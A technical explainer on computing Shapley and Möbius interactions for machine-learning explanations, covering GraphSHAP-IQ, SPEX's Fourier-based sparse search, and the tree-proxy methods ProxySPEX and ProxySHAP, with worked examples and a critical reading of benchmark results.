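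In general, the contribution is a polynomial in p, and a standard integration rule finds its average from a few values of p. Wettenstein and colleagues found that eight values were enough for the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic, even in deep trees. The time is proportional to the number of nodes times d^(s − 1). With 100 features and eight on a path, that factor is 8 for pairs and 64 for triples, while TreeSHAP-IQ's factors are 99 and 4,851. In tests on XGBoost models, pair interactions ran 3.8 to 58 times faster than before on an ordinary processor, and higher orders ran up to 1,200 times faster than with TreeSHAP-IQ.

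### GraphSHAP-IQ

A graph neural network takes a graph as input, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. Each layer updates the numbers that describe a node by combining them with those of its neighbours. After two layers, a node's numbers can depend only on nodes within two steps of it. The network then pools the numbers of all nodes, and a final layer turns the result into a prediction.

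*Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2025) uses this limited reach in a method called GraphSHAP-IQ. Each node is a feature, and masking a node replaces its values with the average over the graph. The method covers common types of graph network if both the pooling (such as a sum or mean) and the final layer are linear. For classification, it explains the raw class score.

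Under these conditions the output is a sum with one term per node, and each term depends only on that node's neighbourhood. A group of nodes has a Möbius coefficient of zero unless some neighbourhood contains the whole group. The coefficient of a group that does fit needs only the coalitions inside it, and these fit in the same neighbourhood. The number of model calls is therefore the number of distinct groups that fit in some neighbourhood, which is at most

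Σ 2^(size of the neighbourhood), summed over all nodes.

In a simple chain of 30 atoms, the exact counts are small.

| Layers | Atoms in the largest neighbourhood | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 116 |
| 2 | 5 | 432 |
| 3 | 7 | 1,600 |

Evaluating all coalitions of 30 atoms would take more than a billion calls, and each added atom would double that number. When the model's known structure is used, each atom added to the chain adds 4, 16 or 64 calls, depending on the number of layers. The number of calls therefore grows linearly with the length of the chain but exponentially with the size of the neighbourhood.

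Real molecules have branches and rings, which make neighbourhoods larger. For one molecule with 30 atoms, Muschalik and colleagues needed 7,693 calls. Their data also included graphs with more than 100 nodes, for which evaluating every coalition would take over 10^30 calls. With one or two layers, many of these graphs needed fewer than 100,000 calls. With three layers, the average reduction in calls ranged from a factor of about 100 to about a million across eight chemical data sets. For graphs with a neighbourhood of more than 23 nodes, however, the reduction was calculated from the formula's upper bound rather than a count of the calls needed.

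The exact values can show interactions that a list of pairs would leave out. In one example, the network had to check a 21-atom molecule for a benzene ring, and the largest positive Möbius coefficient belonged to the set of all six carbon atoms in the ring. GraphSHAP-IQ finds such a group without limiting the interaction order in advance.

The guarantee that distant groups of atoms have no interaction depends on the final layer being linear. When Muschalik and colleagues replaced that layer with a small nonlinear network, accuracy stayed about the same, but nonzero interactions appeared between atoms that shared no neighbourhood. A nonlinear function of a sum can create interactions between its terms, as when squaring x + y produces the term 2xy. The lower-order explanations of the original and modified networks were still similar.

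### Why a transformer offers no such shortcut

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain attention layers, which update each token using a weighted mix of the tokens it can attend to. In many transformers, every token can attend to every other. In those that process text from left to right, the last token can attend to the whole input, and the model predicts the next word from that token. One layer is therefore enough for the output to depend on all n tokens at once. The neighbourhood in GraphSHAP-IQ is then the entire input, so the method would have to evaluate all 2^n coalitions.

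A graph network has the same problem if one node is connected to all the others. Limiting attention to nearby tokens would help less than it might seem, because each layer extends a token's reach. If each token could attend to only four tokens on either side, a token in the middle of a long text would still have a neighbourhood of 49 tokens after six layers, with about 560 trillion coalitions.

The calculation for trees doesn't carry over to transformers either. Each leaf of a tree depends on a few features, whereas a transformer passes mixtures of all the tokens through further nonlinear steps. Expanding its formula into Möbius coefficients could produce a term for every group of tokens. Many of those terms may be close to zero for a particular text, but the architecture doesn't determine which ones, so an explanation method has to find the large terms from the model's outputs.

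## Finding a few large interactions with designed masks

SPEX (Spectral Explainer), a method by Kang and colleagues, searches for the large terms without listing every possible group of features. It uses masks chosen in advance so that a decoder designed to correct transmission errors can identify which groups matter from the model's outputs. The search works only if few groups matter and those groups are small. Kang and colleagues have applied it to film reviews of more than 1,000 words. There is better evidence that SPEX predicts the model's outputs on masked inputs than that the Shapley interactions calculated from its results are accurate.

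### The Fourier form of a value function

SPEX writes the value function as a sum of parity functions:

v(S) = Σ F(T) · (−1)^|S ∩ T|, summed over all groups T.

The sign is positive when an even number of T's members are visible and negative when the number is odd. The Fourier coefficient F(T) is the weight of that pattern in the output:

F(T) = (1/2^n) · Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| · v(S), summed over all coalitions S.

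In the three-feature game, the output averages 4.5 when features 1 and 2 are both visible or both masked, and 1 when exactly one of them is visible. F(12) is half the difference, 1.75.

Kang and colleagues derive the conversions to the usual indices. With s and r for the sizes of S and R,

Banzhaf(S) = (−2)^s · F(S),

SII(S) = (−2)^s · Σ F(R) / (r − s + 1), over all R that contain S and for which r − s is even,

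μ(S) = (−2)^s · Σ F(R), over all R that contain S.

| Group | Fourier | Banzhaf | SII | Möbius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.75 | 5.5 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | −1.75 | 3.5 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.75 | 1.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.75 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.75 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.75 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | −0.75 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A Banzhaf value requires only one Fourier coefficient, while an SII value also includes the coefficients of larger groups. (The conversion table of Butler and colleagues gives −2F(S) as the Banzhaf interaction for groups of every size. That is correct only for single features, and would give the pair {1,2} a value of −3.5 instead of 7.)

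For single features, the SII formula includes only groups of odd order. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to explain why paired sampling works. Replacing a coalition with its complement reverses the sign of every odd-order term and leaves the even-order terms unchanged. Half the difference between the two outputs therefore contains only the odd-order terms, which determine the Shapley values. The SII values of pairs depend only on even-order terms, so the useful quantity for pairs is half the sum of the two outputs.

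### Why SPEX avoids Möbius coefficients

Suppose the output for the fully masked input in the three-feature game is wrong by 1. That output enters every Möbius coefficient with a weight of 1 or −1, so all eight coefficients are wrong by 1. Each Fourier coefficient is wrong by only 1/8, and with 20 features the error would be about one millionth.

If every output has an independent error with variance σ², the Möbius coefficient of a group of five has variance 32σ², because it adds and subtracts 32 outputs. A Fourier coefficient calculated from all coalitions has variance σ²/2^n. Even without random errors, the many small effects that a sparse explanation leaves out act like noise in the search for large ones. Kang and colleagues report that an earlier algorithm for finding sparse Möbius coefficients fails in practice for this reason.

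The mean squared error of an explanation over all 2^n masks equals the sum of the squared errors in its Fourier coefficients. So among explanations with a given number of Fourier terms, the one that keeps the largest coefficients best predicts the output under random masks.

A model can be sparse in the Möbius form but not in the Fourier form, or the reverse. A model that outputs 1 only when ten particular features are all visible has one nonzero Möbius coefficient but 1,024 nonzero Fourier coefficients, each 1/1,024 or −1/1,024. A parity function of ten features has one nonzero Fourier coefficient but 1,024 nonzero Möbius coefficients. Stability under noise is a reason to prefer the Fourier form, but it doesn't guarantee that a given model will have few large Fourier terms.

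### Adding coefficients together in bins

SPEX begins with a small set of masks on which many parity functions are identical. For example, a model with three features might have only two nonzero Fourier coefficients, F(12) = 3 and F(3) = −1, which SPEX does not know. SPEX queries the four coalitions in which features 1 and 3 are either both visible or both masked: the empty coalition, {2}, {1,3} and {1,2,3}. The model outputs 2, −4, −2 and 4.

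A Fourier transform of these four outputs gives four totals, or bins. A group's bin is (x1 + x3, x2), with the sum taken modulo 2, where xi is 1 if the group contains feature i and 0 otherwise. Groups in the same bin have the same parity on all four masks, so the transform can only give the sum of their coefficients.

| Bin | Groups in the bin | Total | Total after shifting feature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
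| (0,0) | empty group, {1,3} | 0 | 0 |
| (1,0) | {1}, {3} | −1 | −1 |
| (0,1) | {2}, {1,2,3} | 0 | 0 |
| (1,1) | {1,2}, {2,3} | 3 | −3 |

The two large coefficients are in different bins, and the b totals are correct. To find out which group each coefficient belongs to, SPEX queries the same masks again with feature 1 switched from visible to masked or from masked to visible. The coalitions are now {1}, {1,2}, {3} and {2,3}. This switch changes the sign of every coefficient whose group contains feature 1. The total in bin (1,1) changes from 3 to −3, so it belongs to {1,2}. The total in bin (1,0) stays at −1, so it belongs to {3}.

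These eight calls cover all eight coalitions, so the method saves no calls at this size. With 100 features, SPEX typically draws b = 8 random sets, adding each feature to each set with probability 1/2. It combines the sets into 2^8 = 256 masks, which give 256 bins. Each bin normally adds up the coefficients of 2^92 groups, but if only 100 groups have large coefficients, most bins contain at most one of them.

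Some large coefficients will still share a bin. If the example also had F(1) = 2, the total in bin (1,0) would be 1 before the shift and −3 after it. A change in size, not just in sign, shows that the bin contains more than one large coefficient. SPEX repeats the procedure with three independent sets of random masks, so groups that share a bin in one set usually separate in another. For 100 large coefficients in 256 bins, a given coefficient has about a 68% chance of being alone in one set, and a 97% chance of being alone in at least one of three.

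### Identifying the group in a bin

SPEX identifies the members of a group by shifting several features at once, which takes fewer than the n shifts needed to test one feature at a time. A coefficient changes sign if its group contains an odd number of the shifted features, so with the right choice of shifts, the pattern of signs identifies the group.

The shifts in SPEX come from a BCH code, an error-correcting code long used in digital communication. The code appends check bits to a message, and each check bit is the parity of a fixed set of message bits. The receiver can use them to repair a limited number of wrong bits. In SPEX, the message has one bit per feature, with a 1 for each member of the group. Shifting exactly the features in a check bit's set measures that check bit.

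The method never observes the message itself, so it gives the decoder n zeros followed by the measured check bits. If the group has three members, three of those zeros are wrong, and the decoder corrects them as if they were transmission errors. A code that corrects t errors therefore identifies the group whenever

(size of the group) + (number of misread signs) ≤ t.

Kang and colleagues set t = 5. The decoder can then recover a group of three even if two signs are misread, but it can recover a group of five only if every sign is right. It is not guaranteed to recover a group of six, so it relies on the assumption that interactions have low order. SPEX also tries reversing the least certain signs, which lets it recover some groups whose first reading has too many errors.

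Once the decoder has found a group, the search continues as follows:

1. Check that the group belongs in that bin and that its pattern of signs closely matches the measured totals.
2. Estimate its coefficient by averaging the totals after correcting their signs.
3. Subtract the coefficient from the bin that contains the group in each of the three sets.
4. Try again to decode the bins that have changed, and stop when no more groups appear.

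In the example with F(1) = 2, a second set of masks might put {1} alone in a bin. Subtracting 2 from the bin that {1} shares with {3} in the first set changes that bin's total from 1 to −1, and the decoder can then identify {3}.

Kang and colleagues leave a theoretical analysis of the full SPEX method to later work. They also report that the sparse transform it is based on failed on all their problems before they modified it. The case for SPEX therefore depends on experiments.

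### The number of model calls

The number of calls is about C · 2^b · t · log₂ n, where C = 3 is the number of sets of masks. The exact count is 3 · 2^b · (s + 1), where s is the number of shifts and the added 1 accounts for the unshifted masks in each set. The last column of the table shows how many calls shifting one feature at a time would take for the longest input in each range.

| Features | Shifts | Calls at b = 8 | Calls with one shift per feature |
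|---|---|---|---|
| 12–36 | 27 | 21,504 | 28,416 |
| 93–215 | 40 | 31,488 | 165,888 |
| 974–1,992 | 55 | 43,008 | 1,530,624 |

Doubling the number of features adds about five shifts, or 3,840 calls at b = 8. Growth is this slow only if the number of large coefficients stays the same. If that number doubles, the method needs twice as many bins, and so twice as many calls, to keep collisions equally rare.

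The masks don't depend on earlier outputs, so all calls can run in parallel. But at ten calls a second, the 43,008 calls for one explanation take about 72 minutes. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that this number of calls may be too high for slow or expensive models.

Reducing b reduces the computation SPEX needs but puts more coefficients in each bin. At b = 4 there are only 16 bins per set, and if 50 coefficients are large, each has about a 4% chance of being alone in its bin. Kang and colleagues report that SPEX often predicted outputs better than additive explanations even at this setting. But when Butler and colleagues tested smaller budgets on four tasks, SPEX was competitive with an additive LASSO fit only at the larger budgets, and in a test of finding influential features it beat LASSO only on film reviews.

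### Predictions on long inputs

The next table compares SPEX at b = 8 with the best explanation that uses single features only. The single-feature methods were SHAP, Banzhaf values and LIME, which fits a sparse additive model with more weight on lightly masked inputs. The scores are R² on random masks that hide each feature with probability one half.

| Task | Features | SPEX | Best single-feature method | Coefficients SPEX found |
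|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 64–127 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 118 |
| Film reviews | 256–511 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 100 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 82 |
| DROP | 128–255 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 59 |
| DROP | 256–511 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 57 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 36 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 73 |

SPEX had the higher score in every row. For the longest reviews, it used an average of 82 coefficients and predicted the outputs better than an additive explanation that can give every word its own value. On DROP passages of 256 to 511 words, its lead was only 0.04, which is weak evidence because the group has only about 20 passages. Even where its lead is clear, SPEX leaves much of the variation unexplained, including 29% for the longest reviews.

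There is little reason to use SPEX for short inputs. It scored 0.87 on HotpotQA inputs of 8 to 15 sentences. For most of these inputs, the budget was large enough to evaluate every coalition, and doing so would have given a perfect score.

### Removing features and matching human labels

Kang and colleagues also tested whether the explanations identify influential features. For each method, they used the explanation to choose the r features whose removal should change the output most, with r ranging from 3 to 7. They then removed those features and measured the change as a fraction of the original output.

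On film reviews of 32 to 63 words, SPEX did about as well as the enumerated order-2 indices. It did better than all other methods on DROP and HotpotQA inputs of that size, and better than the single-feature methods on inputs with 64 to 127 features. In the charts on Kang and colleagues' conference poster, removing a few words changed a review's score by roughly 80% to 220%, while the changes were around 1% on DROP and around half a percent on HotpotQA. So SPEX's lead on the two question-answering tasks involves very small changes in the model's output.

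In another test, Kang and colleagues used HotpotQA's human labels, which mark the sentences a person needs to answer each question. They took the ten strongest interactions in each explanation, calculated the share of sentences in each interaction that were labeled, and averaged the ten shares. They compared SPEX with order-3 Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf because no question needed more than three sentences. SPEX led by 8.8, 9.2 and 6.2 percentage points with 1,344, 5,376 and 21,504 calls, respectively.

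The chart's scale is marked only up to 30%, so most of the sentences in the top interactions had no label. A group of just one labelled sentence also gets a full score, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the method found the right combination. The labels record what a person needs, which may differ from what the model used.

A more convincing example has a long input of 128 sentences. The question was on which day of the week a magazine comes out, and the magazine was described only as the one that had nominated the actor George Rainsford for an award. Answering required combining an article about Rainsford with one about the magazine, *TV Choice*. The strongest third-order interaction SPEX found was between exactly the three labelled sentences.

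Kang and colleagues also examined a trick version of the trolley problem, in which the trolley heads away from the people on the track. The models had to judge whether the statement "You should not pull the lever" was true. GPT-4o mini wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. Using SPEX, they found a negative fourth-order interaction among the two occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". They suggest that the model was reacting to the familiar version of the puzzle.

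Llama-3.2-3B answered the same question correctly in 11.8% of trials. The last sentence of the puzzle says that pulling the lever could cause physical strain, which should make the correct answer easier to find. SPEX gave negative values to many words in that sentence, whereas SHAP gave positive values to most words around "pulling" and "lever". Deleting the sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%, as the SPEX values suggested. This is only one prompt, but it includes a check of the explanation against the model's behaviour, unlike the GPT-4o mini example.

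### How sparse and low-order real models are

Kang and colleagues support the sparsity assumption partly by pointing out that SPEX finds only a tiny share of all possible coefficients to be nonzero, below 10^−300 for the longest reviews. But SPEX has only 768 bins at b = 8, so it can return only hundreds of the 2^n coefficients, and the share would be tiny for any model with a long input.

The number of coefficients SPEX finds falls from 118 to 82 as the reviews get longer. R² falls too, so SPEX may be missing many small effects in long reviews, or fewer groups may matter in them. The predictive scores are better evidence of sparsity than the number of coefficients. Using tree models, Butler and colleagues also found that about 200 Fourier coefficients predicted outputs as well as the full set for film reviews and for images with captions.

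The short inputs allow a more direct test of the low-order assumption. Because errors in Fourier coefficients directly determine prediction error, the R² of an exact fit up to order 4 is the share of the output's variance that comes from orders 1 to 4. The Faith-Banzhaf fits on inputs of 8 to 15 features were close to exact, and at order 4 they scored 1.00 on film reviews but 0.84 on HotpotQA. Groups of more than four features therefore contributed almost nothing to the sentiment scores, but about 16% of the variance when Llama-3.2-3B answered questions.

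The 2026 paper by Fumagalli and colleagues, which shares three authors with SPEX, examines higher-order interactions in DistilBERT with 14 words and a vision transformer with 16 patches. It finds that interactions of order 5 and higher remain active in both networks but are negligible in the tree models it tests. Fumagalli and colleagues measured this using SPEX with a budget of 100,000 samples. That is a strange choice, since 16 features have only 65,536 coalitions and a full transform would have given the exact coefficients.

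However, an estimator that assumes all effects of order 5 and higher are zero provides independent evidence. The assumption greatly increased error for two neural networks. The estimator's mean squared error for Shapley values was 21 times that of a regression without interactions for DistilBERT, and 15 times for the vision transformer. The assumption helped for a tree model of breast cancer with 30 features, where the estimator's error was one-fiftieth of the regression's.

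This seems to conflict with the score of 1.00 for film reviews, since both studies used DistilBERT. The studies used different texts and hid words in different ways, which may explain part of the difference. High-order terms can also cause large errors in Shapley values even when they make up a tiny share of the variance, because variance and Shapley values weight coalitions differently.

### Whether a good R² means accurate Shapley interactions

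Butler and colleagues write that high faithfulness implies accurate Fourier coefficients. This is true of the coefficients taken together, since their squared errors add up to the unexplained variance. High faithfulness also gives some assurance about Banzhaf interactions, which depend on one coefficient each. The assurance is weaker for larger groups, because converting a coefficient to an interaction multiplies its error by 4 for a pair and by 8 for a triple. It is weaker still for SII, which adds up the coefficients of many larger groups, most of which a sparse explanation may have dropped.

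Suppose each of a model's ten features adds 1 to the output, and the model adds another 5 when all ten are visible. Each feature's exact Shapley value is 1 + 5/10 = 1.5, and each pair's SII value is 5/9, or about 0.56. A random mask leaves all ten features visible with probability 1/1,024, so the extra 5 hardly affects R². The Fourier coefficients of pairs and larger groups have magnitudes of only about 0.005, so a sparse method would probably drop them and keep only the additive explanation that best predicts outputs under random masks.

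| Explanation | Value of each feature | Prediction for the full input | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best additive prediction | 1.01 | 10.05 | 0.99 |
| Exact Shapley values | 1.5 | 15 | −1.66 |

The additive explanation has an almost perfect R², but its Shapley values are a third too low and it misses every pair interaction. It also predicts about 10 for the full input, while the model returns 15.

The mismatch is worse for long inputs, because random masks nearly always leave close to half the features visible. With 1,000 features, almost all of the 10,000 test masks leave between 437 and 563 visible. SII gives equal weight to every coalition size, so that range accounts for only about 13% of the weight in a pair's SII value. A good R² on these masks is weak evidence of a good fit at other sizes, including inputs with only a few words masked.

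Fumagalli and colleagues found some evidence that this matters in practice when they tested FourierSHAP, which also fits a sparse Fourier representation and calculates Shapley values from it. On DistilBERT its mean squared error was about 250 times that of a regression without interactions, and it had the worst average rank of the 11 methods compared. The result shows that converting a sparse Fourier representation into Shapley values can produce large errors, but it does not measure SPEX's accuracy, because FourierSHAP is a different algorithm.

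OddSHAP uses a sparse search only to select Fourier terms. It then refits those terms with the Shapley weighting, matching the empty and full inputs exactly. As with PolySHAP, this second fit would give exact Shapley values if it used every coalition. With 10,000 calls and about 1,000 regression terms, OddSHAP's errors were at most a sixth of those of the regression without interactions on every value function shown. OddSHAP computes values for single features, so a similar second fit for the SII values of pairs would need its own proof and tests.

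### Why SHAP's negative R² is not a comparable failure

SHAP's R² on the longest film reviews was −17.31, compared with 0.59 for LIME and Banzhaf values. R² can be negative even without estimation error. In the ten-feature model, the exact Shapley values have an R² of −1.66 because they have to account for the extra 5 in the full input, which almost never appears in the test masks.

Most of that error is a constant offset. SHAP's predictions have to match the outputs for the empty and full inputs, so on random masks their average is halfway between those two outputs. In the example, that average is 7.5, while the model's average output is about 5. Adding the best constant to the predictions raises R² from −1.66 to 0.76 without changing any feature's SHAP value.

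An offset could also explain why SHAP's score generally falls as the reviews get longer. If the outputs vary little when about half of a long review is visible, R² divides the squared offset by a small variance. A score of −17.31 corresponds to a typical error of only about 4.3 standard deviations of the output. Sampling error may lower the score further, since it is difficult to estimate more than 1,000 Shapley values from about 43,000 calls.

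The negative scores show that SHAP values predict the outputs of half-masked reviews poorly, but the estimated SHAP values could still be accurate, and SPEX might not estimate them better. Testing this would require comparing both methods' Shapley values with exact ones, which is possible for short inputs or for models with a known formula.

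## Fitting tree models as proxies

SPEX designs its masks so that a decoder can find the important groups, and this takes tens of thousands of model calls. Proxy methods instead use random masks, fit a simpler model to the outputs, and calculate that model's interactions without further calls to the original model.

Two recent methods use ensembles of decision trees as the proxy. Butler and colleagues designed ProxySPEX to predict a model's outputs from fewer calls than SPEX needs. Thies and colleagues designed ProxySHAP to estimate Shapley and Banzhaf interactions accurately. Both methods depend on how closely the trees match the model.

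### How ProxySPEX works

ProxySPEX has four steps:

1. Draw random masks and run the model once on each.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees that predict the output from the list of visible features. Boosting adds trees one at a time, and each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones.
3. Convert the trees into Fourier coefficients and keep only the largest.
4. Refit those coefficients to the sampled outputs by regression, if this improves predictions on masks left out of the fit.

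A single tree can represent the three-feature game exactly. It checks whether feature 1 is visible, then feature 2, then feature 3, and stops as soon as one is hidden. Its four leaves hold 0, 2, 6 and 12.

The conversion starts at the leaves and works upwards. At a split on feature i, suppose a group T has coefficient H in the branch where i is hidden and V in the branch where i is visible. Then the coefficient at the split is (H + V)/2 for T and (H − V)/2 for T with i added.

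| Group | After the split on 3 | After the split on 2 | After the split on 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 9 | 5.5 | 2.75 |
| 3 | −3 | −1.5 | −0.75 |
| 2 | | −3.5 | −1.75 |
| 2 and 3 | | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 | | | −2.75 |
| 1 and 3 | | | 0.75 |
| 1 and 2 | | | 1.75 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | | | −0.75 |

The last column matches the Fourier coefficients given earlier for this game. A tree with d levels of splits can have up to 4^d nonzero coefficients, or about a million for d = 10, so the conversion becomes slow for deep trees.

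### Why trees need a hierarchy

A tree-fitting algorithm adds one split at a time, each time choosing the one that most reduces the squared error. If all coalitions are equally likely, a first split on feature i reduces the mean squared error by F(i)², the square of that feature's own Fourier coefficient. In the game the reductions are 7.6, 3.1 and 0.6, so the algorithm starts with feature 1 and then builds the exact tree.

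For a parity function of five features, all five single-feature coefficients are zero, so no first split looks useful. The interaction appears only after four correct splits.

ProxySPEX therefore relies on a hierarchy, in which a large high-order interaction comes with large interactions among its subsets. Butler and colleagues measure this with the direct subset rate. Take the k groups with the largest Fourier coefficients. For each group, find the share of its members whose removal leaves another group on the list, then average these shares over all k groups. If the list contains the empty group, {1}, {2} and {1,3}, the shares are 1, 1, 1 and 1/2, and the rate is 7/8. (The empty group counts as 1 by convention.)

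The coefficients were estimated with SPEX on 20 samples from a film-review task and an image-captioning task, with masks added until R² exceeded 0.9. The direct subset rate was above 80% for every list length tested.

That figure alone is weaker evidence than it seems, because each group of one feature scores 1 whenever the empty group is on the list. A list with the empty group, 80 single features and 19 pairs whose features are not listed individually would have a rate of 81% without any hierarchy among its interactions. But the share of listed groups that can be built up one feature at a time without leaving the list was close to 100% on both tasks, which rules this out.

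These tests used DistilBERT and CLIP, which do not generate text. The evidence for a hierarchy in the Llama models that answer questions is indirect. ProxySPEX predicted their outputs better than an additive fit did.

On film reviews and on a synthetic function with a complete hierarchy, boosted trees also predicted better than LASSO, random forests and small neural networks. The trees did poorly on a synthetic function made of ten random groups of five features with no smaller groups, a limitation Butler and colleagues acknowledge. SPEX doesn't have this limitation, because its decoder identifies each group without first finding its subsets.

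### Calls and predictions

The experiments covered film reviews and DROP passages with 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA inputs with 64 to 128 sentences, and captioned images with 60 to 85 patches and words. For n features, the budget was 2, 4, 6 or 8 times n·log₂ n calls, which is 4,096 to 16,384 calls for 256 features. The last column gives how many calls SPEX makes with its usual 256 bins.

| Features | Smallest budget | Largest budget | SPEX |
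|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 768 | 3,072 | 27,648 |
| 128 | 1,792 | 7,168 | 31,488 |
| 256 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 35,328 |
| 512 | 9,216 | 36,864 | 39,168 |

The n·log₂ n rule is a rough guide from the theory of sparse signals. It assumes that the number of important interactions grows in proportion to n, while the SPEX budget assumes it stays fixed. At 1,000 features, the largest ProxySPEX budget would be about 80,000 calls, nearly twice that of SPEX. ProxySPEX needs fewer calls than SPEX to reach a given R², but this advantage is not guaranteed to persist for much longer inputs.

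ProxySPEX predicted outputs on new random masks about 15% to 25% better than LASSO, which was used here as an additive model and stopped improving as the budget grew. Butler and colleagues' conference poster compares ProxySPEX with SPEX on two of the four tasks. To reach the same R², SPEX needed 8.6 to 12.8 times as many calls on film reviews and 6.7 to 9.0 times as many on captioned images. ProxySPEX was only about three and five times faster, respectively, because fitting the trees also takes time.

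The poster also compares ProxySPEX with KernelSHAP at finding the ten features with the largest Shapley values. ProxySPEX found more of them with n·log₂ n model calls or fewer, which is at most nine calls per feature. Exact values are infeasible to compute for inputs this long, so the reference values must be estimates.

### Training images and attention heads

A feature can also be a training example or a component of the model. In one case study, the features are the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled pictures. Computing the value function means training an image classifier on a subset of the images and measuring how strongly it favours the correct label for one test image, so each "model call" is a complete training run. Butler and colleagues reused 300,000 runs from an earlier project, which is only 0.38 times n·log₂ n, where n is the number of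 features.

For 60 test images, they looked for redundant groups of training images, whose contributions overlap, and synergistic groups, which help more together than separately. The redundant groups they show contain near-duplicates, while the synergistic ones often combine different visual attributes. The evidence is mainly examples, and they concede that their rule doesn't isolate synergy perfectly. For a picture of a frog, for instance, one group labeled synergistic consisted of redundant bird images.

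The second case study tests ProxySPEX more directly, by using it to prune a model. The features are the 96 attention heads in three neighbouring layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and the value function is the model's accuracy on 120 history questions when only some of these heads are active. Evaluating 5,000 random subsets took about two and a half hours, and ProxySPEX used the results to choose which heads to keep. On 111 new questions, the resulting models were more accurate than those pruned using LASSO or the best of 5,000 random subsets. The gains marked on the poster range from 1% to 11%. One question is worth 0.9 percentage points, so the smallest gains could be chance.

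The Fourier coefficients also show how much of the variation in accuracy comes from interactions.

| Layers | Single heads | Interactions within a layer | Interactions across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| 14–16 | 67% | 23% | 10% |
| 30–32 | 51% | 39% | 10% |

Some of the interaction within layers may come from the method of removing heads. When the experiment switches off heads, it scales up the combined output of the remaining heads in that layer, so each head's effect depends on how many others are active. But this happens at every depth, so it doesn't obviously explain the increase from 8% to 39%.

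### ProxySHAP: adding back what the proxy missed

Trees that fit imperfectly have different interactions from the model. ProxySHAP corrects for this by using the linearity of the interaction indices:

I(S) for the model = I(S) for the proxy + I(S) for the residual.

The residual is the model's output minus the proxy's prediction. Thies and colleagues calculate the proxy's interaction indices exactly with the leaf formula described earlier. They estimate the residual's indices with SHAP-IQ, using the same model calls they used to fit the trees.

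Suppose the proxy for the three-feature game is a single tree with two levels. Its best fit predicts 0 when feature 1 is hidden, 2 when feature 1 is visible but feature 2 is hidden, and 9 when both are visible, which is the average of the true outputs 6 and 12. The residual is therefore −3 for the coalition {1,2}, 3 for all three features, and 0 elsewhere.

| Pair | SII of the proxy | SII of the residual | SII of the game |
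|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2} | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| {1,3} | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| {2,3} | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Without a correction, the proxy misses two of the three interactions, no matter how many calls the method makes. Adding an estimate of the residual's SII removes this bias on average but adds sampling noise. If SHAP-IQ draws coalition sizes uniformly and independently, the correction for {1,3} has a variance of 27/m after m draws. An estimate for the same pair without a proxy has a variance of 267/m, about ten times as large, because the outputs are larger than the residuals.

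For {1,2}, however, the proxy is already correct, so the correction adds a variance of 36/m without removing any bias. In general, correcting a value helps when the variance it adds is smaller than the squared bias it removes.

The variance bound for SHAP-IQ shows why correcting a proxy's bias becomes harder for larger groups of features. Suppose a proxy for a model with 100 features is never wrong by more than 0.1, and the correction uses 10,000 model calls. The correction's standard deviation is then at most about 0.015 for a pair and 0.076 for a triple, so a bias of 0.03 would be worth correcting for a pair but perhaps not for a triple.

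These calculations assume that the proxy is fixed before the sampling starts. ProxySHAP uses the same calls for both steps, so the bound does not strictly apply, as Thies and colleagues acknowledge. When they tried separate samples, the estimates got worse, presumably because each step then had fewer calls. If the sample includes every coalition, the corrected estimate is exact.

### When to apply the correction

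Thies and colleagues recommend correcting only when the input has fewer than about 30 features, or when the number of calls m is much larger than n^(k − 1), where k is the highest order computed. They tested this on 32 tabular data sets:

- For single features, the correction reliably helped.
- For pairs, it helped with up to 90 features if the budget was large enough. For medium-sized inputs, that meant more than 10,000 calls.
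- For triples, it increased the error above 30 features, even with large budgets.
- For Banzhaf interactions of pairs, it stopped helping at about 35 features with 35,000 calls.

The second half of the rule is vague. Correcting triples did harm at about 31 features and 10,000 calls, even though 10,000 is more than ten times n^(k − 1), which is 961 for triples of 31 features. The results support correcting pairs when the budget is generous and leaving triples uncorrected except in short inputs.

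Another advantage of the uncorrected version for long inputs is that most of its values are exactly zero, as they are for any tree model with many features. The correction gives a noisy value to almost every group of features. With 1,000 features, that would mean about half a million pair values, most of them noise if few pairs interact.

### The benchmark and its exact values

The benchmark covers 54 data sets. Thies and colleagues explained 30 inputs from each and measured the relative error, the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared true values. A method that returned zero for every interaction would score 1. Thies and colleagues obtained the exact interactions needed for this comparison in three ways.

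| Source of exact values | Data sets | Features | Models explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating every coalition | 28 | 12–25 | TabPFN, DistilBERT, image classifiers |
| Leaf formula | 24 | 30–1,776 | XGBoost, LightGBM |
| GraphSHAP-IQ | 2 | 25 and 35 | graph neural networks |

TabPFN is a neural network for tables. XGBoost and LightGBM are boosted tree ensembles. Two more models were synthetic, with 70 and 90 features, and were built from known Möbius coefficients.

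The baselines were permutation sampling, SHAP-IQ, SVARM-IQ, KernelSHAP-IQ and ProxySPEX. Some version of ProxySHAP usually had the lowest error, often by several orders of magnitude. The main exception was pairs in data sets with 33 to 36 features, where KernelSHAP-IQ could have the lowest error when it had enough calls. The paper's summary omits this exception and states that ProxySHAP has the lowest error at both small and large budgets.

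ProxySHAP can also use a regression with interaction columns as its proxy. The regression sometimes did better than the trees, for example on one of the graph data sets, but like other regression methods, it has the problem of a growing number of columns. For triples, the tree version beat all the baselines on every data set and at every budget.

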